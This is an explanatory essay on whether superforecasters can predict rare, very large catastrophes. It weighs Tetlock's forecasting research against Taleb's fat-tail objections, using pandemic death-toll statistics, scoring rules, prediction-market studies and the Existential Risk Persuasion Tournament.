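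They make the same point about the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Superforecasting Notes*, another reader's summary, recounts that analysts had worried about such a plot for years. In 1998 the US aviation regulator examined a scenario in which hijackers flew cargo planes into the World Trade Center. The wars that followed the attacks changed history far more than the attacks alone would have, and superforecasters have done well on questions such as whether one country will invade another. That is a good reason to consult them after a shock, but it does not answer Taleb's objection about size, because a correct forecast that the United States would invade Afghanistan would not have predicted how long the war would last or how many people would die.

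Tetlock told his 2015 class that swans come in "varying degrees of grayness". As evidence, he showed a list of supposed black swans from *Global Trends 2030*, a US intelligence report. The list included pandemics, cyberattacks and the collapse of the European Union, all of which people were already discussing. A real black swan, he said, would sound laughable, like conclusive proof of parallel universes. He also recalled that in the 1960s experts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, predicted permanent lunar bases and an accidental nuclear war but missed the internet and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

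Tetlock proposed early-warning indicators for the grey swans. These are clusters of short-range questions, updated from year to year, about events that would make a particular disaster more likely. An indicator is less useful the more often it appears without the disaster. Suppose a war breaks out in 1% of years, and a naval clash comes before 80% of wars but also happens in 20% of peaceful years. A clash then raises the chance of war from 1% to just under 4%. Tournaments can show who is good at predicting clashes, but the 80% and 20% figures have to come from the few wars on record or from somebody's judgment.

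He also proposed checking whether forecasts of rare events are coherent, that is, consistent with the rules of probability. Someone who thinks they are as likely to be paralysed in a car accident within the next week as within the next year has made a mistake, since the year includes the week. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that such a person could still be a fairly good forecaster. Tetlock thought coherence was necessary for accuracy but not sufficient, and some evidence suggests that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters. He and Kahneman tested whether forecasters gave the Syrian regime a higher chance of falling when the question covered a longer period. Superforecasters did so more than others, and more than Kahneman had expected.

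Coherence is a weak test of tail forecasts, though. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of more than a million war deaths at 1% and of more than ten million at 0.001%, while another says 1% and 0.3%. Both are coherent, but the first pair implies a tail index of 3 and the second about 0.5, so they disagree enormously about expected deaths.

Tetlock and colleagues call COVID-19 "only grayish", closer to white than black. They note that textbooks had warned of such a pandemic twenty years earlier, and they say that warning signals grew stronger in the autumn of 2019. They give no source for those signals, and the World Health Organization first learned of the outbreak on 31 December. The textbooks are better evidence, but they showed only that a pandemic was likely at some point, not how many people it would kill.

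### Track records and concessions

Each side also challenged the other to show results. Tetlock and colleagues asked Taleb to be as open about his hedging returns as IARPA had been about its forecasts. Universa, the investment firm Taleb is affiliated with, had claimed a return of 4,144% for March 2020. The finance writer Aaron Brown argued that this was a return on the month's premium alone, and that the true figure was 12.8%, against an average monthly loss of 0.22%. Taleb and colleagues replied that qualified investors could always see the audited returns, that Brown had a conflict of interest, and that a single trading record proves nothing. They then asked why the superforecasters, if they are so good, are not rich. Neither challenge settles the statistical question. A crash hedge's returns depend on option prices and how often markets crash, so it can lose money even if Taleb is right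 about fat tails. Superforecasters could be skilled without getting rich, because many geopolitical questions have no large market to bet in. Their teams beat the tournament's prediction markets by 15% to 30%, but Tetlock acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, that those markets may have been too thinly traded. Even if superforecasters did get rich on yes/no bets, Taleb could still say that they had shown no skill at estimating the size of a catastrophe.

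Tetlock concedes more than Taleb's replies acknowledge. He and his co-authors write that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, partly because comparing forecasts of rare events takes a huge number of questions. They accept that estimating the tail of a great war would take different methods, with forecasts of the whole distribution and scoring rules that penalize missed rare events more heavily. They also accept that the usual measure of discrimination, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, becomes unstable for very rare events, though they hope newer measures will be more stable.

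Forecasters can also predict only so far ahead. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project looked one to six months ahead, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. It also quotes Tetlock and Gardner as saying that nobody has shown they can predict politics or economics ten years out, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. Sea walls and building codes have to last much longer than that. For plans beyond the forecasting horizon, Tetlock and Gardner recommend "adaptability and resilience" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superforecasting Quotes*). Taleb recommends something similar for fat-tailed risks in general.

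Superforecasters might still help with some events that are rarer or more distant than those in ordinary tournament questions. Tetlock and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody knew at what point events became too rare or distant to forecast, because nobody had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters could produce teams able to handle tail risks. They were about to study this, and invited specialists in extreme value theory to take part, either as forecasters or by setting the thresholds for acceptable risk.

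## What the evidence says about forecasting rare and very large harms

Taleb's claim that pandemics have a tail index well below 1 comes from Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), a short study in *Nature Physics*. It covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000, but the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths, and adding the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 flu brings the share to nearly three-quarters. Pandemics are therefore fat-tailed in the ordinary sense, whatever curve one fits to the data.

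### The tail of pandemics

The tail index, α, is much less certain. Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory to fit a curve to the roughly 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths. Their estimate corresponds to an α of about 0.62, and their standard error implies a 95% range from 0.38 to 1.66. With a Pareto tail, about 17% of epidemics that kill at least a million people would go on to kill at least 100 million if α were 0.38, but only about 0.05% would if α were 1.66. In their table, one in eighteen did. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might show that the average is finite, but they add that the variance would still be infinite, so past averages would remain unreliable.

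Cirillo and Taleb also checked whether bad historical records could explain the result. They made 10,000 copies of the data in which each death toll varied at random by up to 20%, and another 10,000 that each left out between one and seven epidemics. The estimated α stayed below 1 in all of them. But changing every toll by up to 20% hardly affects the contrast between an epidemic that killed 200,000 people and one that killed 137 million, and neither test makes up for having only 25 large epidemics. The death tolls are also uncertain by much more than 20%. Estimates for the Plague of Justinian run from 25 million to 100 million deaths, although Cirillo and Taleb say their conclusions also hold for the lowest and highest estimates.

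An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale of deaths until 7.7 billion, the world population, becomes infinity. Smaller numbers barely change. The Black Death's 137.5 million, for example, becomes about 138.7 million. They fit the curve on the stretched scale and convert the results back, which gives an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that kill more than 200,000 people. By that estimate, the simple average of past epidemics, 13.9 million, is nearly a third too low.

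The physicist Álvaro Corral disputed the choice of curve. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted a Pareto tail with an α of 0.344 to the epidemics that killed more than about 33,000 people, but found that a lognormal curve, which has a finite average, fitted almost as well. In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), he simulated epidemics from a truncated lognormal curve and could not distinguish them statistically from the real ones. He concluded that the data are compatible with a Pareto tail but provide no evidence in its favour. This is a good objection to treating α < 1 as established, but it weakens Taleb's practical point less, because a lognormal curve wide enough to fit these epidemics also puts most of the expected deaths in a few enormous ones.

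Neither curve gives the chance that a large pandemic will start in a given year. The table lists ten epidemics that killed at least a million people before 1850, or about one every 230 years, and eight since then, or about one every 21 years. Missing records and a growing population probably explain much of the difference. Taleb and colleagues warn that faster global travel makes historical intervals a poor guide to current risk. Faster travel would raise the risk, while antibiotics, which can cure plague, would lower it. Estimating the current rate therefore takes judgment, and forecasters might be able to help.

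### Superforecasters and COVID-19

Good Judgment's superforecasters badly missed an early question about the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's April 2020 post *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*, on 20 February 2020 they gave a 3% chance to more than 200,000 cases worldwide a month later. By 20 March the World Health Organization had counted about 234,000. The squared error on that outcome is (0.03 − 1)² = 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

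The question was about a size threshold, so it was closer to Taleb's concerns than a question about an election would be. It also supports his warning about small errors in growth rates. On 20 February, China's outbreak was slowing, and only about 1,100 of the world's 76,000 cases were in other countries. The world total a month later would be about 140,000 if cases outside China doubled every five days, and about 240,000 if they doubled every four days.

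One miss is weak evidence about calibration, and specialists also forecast the size of the pandemic poorly. In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and about 2,000 laypeople to estimate four numbers, including the country's COVID-19 death toll by the end of the year. For each number, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The experts did better than the laypeople, but on average only 1.8 of their four ranges contained the true figure, compared with the three expected if they were well calibrated.

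Alexander thought the worse failure was in how people used the probabilities. Journalists and officials treated an unproven danger as no danger, when even a 10% chance of a pandemic would have justified preparing for one. Taleb would agree that preparing was justified, though Alexander reached that conclusion by comparing costs and probabilities.

Prediction markets now offer odds on outbreaks as soon as the news breaks. In May 2026, after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, traders on Polymarket put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19%. By the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the estimate had fallen to 5%. The bet covered only whether a pandemic would be declared, not how many people would die.

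### Scoring forecasts of rare events

For tail risks, Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score, which they call "extremely punitive" toward forecasters who miss events of tiny probability. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability q receives a penalty of −ln q. The penalty is 6.9 for someone who said 1 in 1,000 and 9.2 for someone who said 1 in 10,000. Under the Brier score, the same two forecasters would get almost identical penalties of 0.998 and 0.9998.

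Telling the two forecasters apart takes fewer questions with the logarithmic score, but still a huge number. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the first forecaster is right.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead of the better forecaster, per question | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
| Independent questions before the expected lead equals one standard error | about 5,000 | about 2,700 |
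| Questions before it equals two standard errors | about 20,000 | about 11,000 |
| Chance that the worse forecaster is ahead after 10,000 questions | 7% | 1% |

The Good Judgment Project had about 100 questions a year, so collecting 10,000 would take a century. The questions would also have to be independent, and questions about great wars are not, because one war could settle many of them at once.

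A better scoring rule would not help much, because the real obstacle is the shortage of events. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, shows that for a given rate of false alarms, no test is better than one based on this ratio at telling the two forecasters' hypotheses apart.

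Jonas Brehmer and Kirstin Strokorb proved a similar result for forecasts of a whole distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) shows that average scores cannot reliably separate forecasts with different tail indices. The proof rests on the fact that mixing a thin-tailed forecast with a tiny chance, say one in a billion, of a draw from a very fat-tailed curve gives it the fat curve's tail index but leaves its expected score almost the same. This strongly supports Taleb's view that a tournament cannot certify anyone's knowledge of the far tail. It does not show that forecasts are useless at particular thresholds, such as a million deaths, where a score can at least in principle reward the right probability.

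Judging forecasters only by the disasters that happened is also a mistake, because someone who predicts a catastrophe every year will look best. Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this the "forecaster's dilemma" in a 2017 paper.

### A million forecasts

The largest recent study of calibration covers 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University led the study, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2026. The abstract, quoted in full by the economist Tabarrok in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), reports that the forecasts were well calibrated overall but had systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to a Russian-language news report, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events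 related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those related to elections.

The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract omits this claim. The more cautious version is easier to defend, since good calibration across a million mostly ordinary forecasts doesn't imply good calibration on a one-in-a-thousand war. If 10,000 independent contracts each had a 0.1% chance of resolving yes, about ten would, give or take three. Counting them would be a reasonable test of 0.1% forecasts in general, but the ten events might be football upsets or surprise resignations rather than wars.

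Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, argues, as Kahneman did, that well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. So he compared prediction markets with other forecasts by Brier score, and found that the markets did better in almost every area except sports betting. On geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, an academic system that forecasts combat deaths. But he warns that Brier scores can be misleadingly good when events are rare. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, someone who always says "never" has an expected score of 0.001, and someone who knows the exact probability has one of 0.000999.

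Markets can also overprice long-range disasters. If a contract on a war next year costs 2 cents, a trader who is sure the war will not happen can bet against it by paying 98 cents now to receive a dollar in a year. That return of about 2% may be less than a savings account pays, so unless the market pays interest on the stake, the price can stay too high. A contract on human extinction can instead be priced too low, because nobody would be alive to collect a winning bet.

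### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the economist Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global disasters by 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. They had to explain their reasoning and could win prizes for persuading others.

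| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

Months of argument did little to reduce the disagreement between the two groups. Since nobody can score these forecasts before 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but participants who make a mistake common to both groups will still do well.

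The forecasts address one of Taleb's complaints because they contain information about the size of the harm. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as the threshold for a catastrophe, so the two probabilities can be treated as two points on a survival function. The superforecasters' 9% and 1% imply a tail index of log₁₀(9), or about 0.95, and the experts' 20% and 6% imply about 0.5. This is a rough calculation from group medians, but both groups evidently believed in very fat tails. Their disagreement also makes a large difference to expected deaths, which are at least 144 million under the superforecasters' probabilities and at least 592 million under the experts', counting only the minimum deaths in each category.

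Some of the tournament's short-range questions have been resolved, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. On that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. Both groups expected much slower progress. But over all the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. The people with the best short-range scores also didn't hold distinctive views about extinction, so the early results don't show which group is right about 2100.

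The way a question is asked can affect the forecast more than who answers it. When the researchers asked members of the public about the risk of extinction from AI, the median answer was about 5%. When they asked for odds instead, and gave examples of rare events such as death by lightning, the median fell below one in a million. People with no feel for the difference between 1% and 0.0001% may choose a number that looks small. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but they got it on questions where such tiny numbers seldom matter.

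A 2025 study by the same institute asked more manageable questions. Biosecurity experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when the researchers had existing models tested, one already matched the team. This showed that the capability forecast was wrong, but nobody can check the fivefold increase in risk in the same way, though it is what a government would most want to know.

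Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to find out how quickly this success declines on other kinds. AI can easily produce thousands of forecasts about rare disasters, but it cannot supply the thousands of outcomes needed to score them.

### What a more precise probability is worth

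Taleb's question about 15% and 17% in the South China Sea can be answered fairly exactly. Suppose a company could lose $100 million, and the precaution that would prevent the loss is equally likely to cost anything up to $100 million. If the company uses 15% when the true probability is 17%, it makes the wrong decision only when the precaution costs between $15 million and $17 million. That happens 2% of the time, and the average mistake costs $1 million, so the error costs $20,000 on average. This is small for one company, but if many companies use the same forecast, their combined loss is probably more than the forecast's price.

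If precautions of every price up to the possible loss are equally likely, the average cost of an error in a probability forecast is half the square of the error, multiplied by the possible loss. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out this connection between the Brier score and the value of forecasts in the 1960s. The assumption about prices is a poor one for catastrophes, where most realistic precautions cost a tiny fraction of the possible loss. Suppose a pandemic would cost $10 trillion and the prices of the available precautions are spread evenly up to $100 billion. A government that thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000 will wrongly reject precautions that cost between $1 billion and $10 billion, and lose about $400 million on average. If prices were spread evenly up to $10 trillion, the average loss would be only $4 million. The logarithmic score gives more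 weight to errors that affect cheap precautions, and this seems a better reason to use it than its harshness.

All of this assumes that the size of the loss is known. If a conflict might cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion, raising its forecast probability from 15% to 17% increases the expected loss by 13%, while changing the assumed size could increase it a hundredfold. Taleb is right that effort here should go first into estimating the size.

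Other evidence favours precision, at least for ordinary questions. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues, including Tetlock, rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from the IARPA tournament to broad categories like those intelligence agencies use for phrases such as "very likely". In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), they report that rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and that superforecasters lost the most accuracy. So the fine distinctions contained information, though more accurate forecasts do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

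People disagree about whether anyone acts on such numbers. The computer scientist Recht (2026), in *No One Buys Corn in the Corn Market*, says that prediction markets "don't inform decision-making" and exist for gambling. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* argues instead that they are useful for monitoring risks, such as a Pakistani strike on India by Friday or at least 10,000 measles cases in the United States in 2026.

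In experiments published in 2017, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how numerical probabilities affect the decisions of national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received verbal ones. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at estimating.
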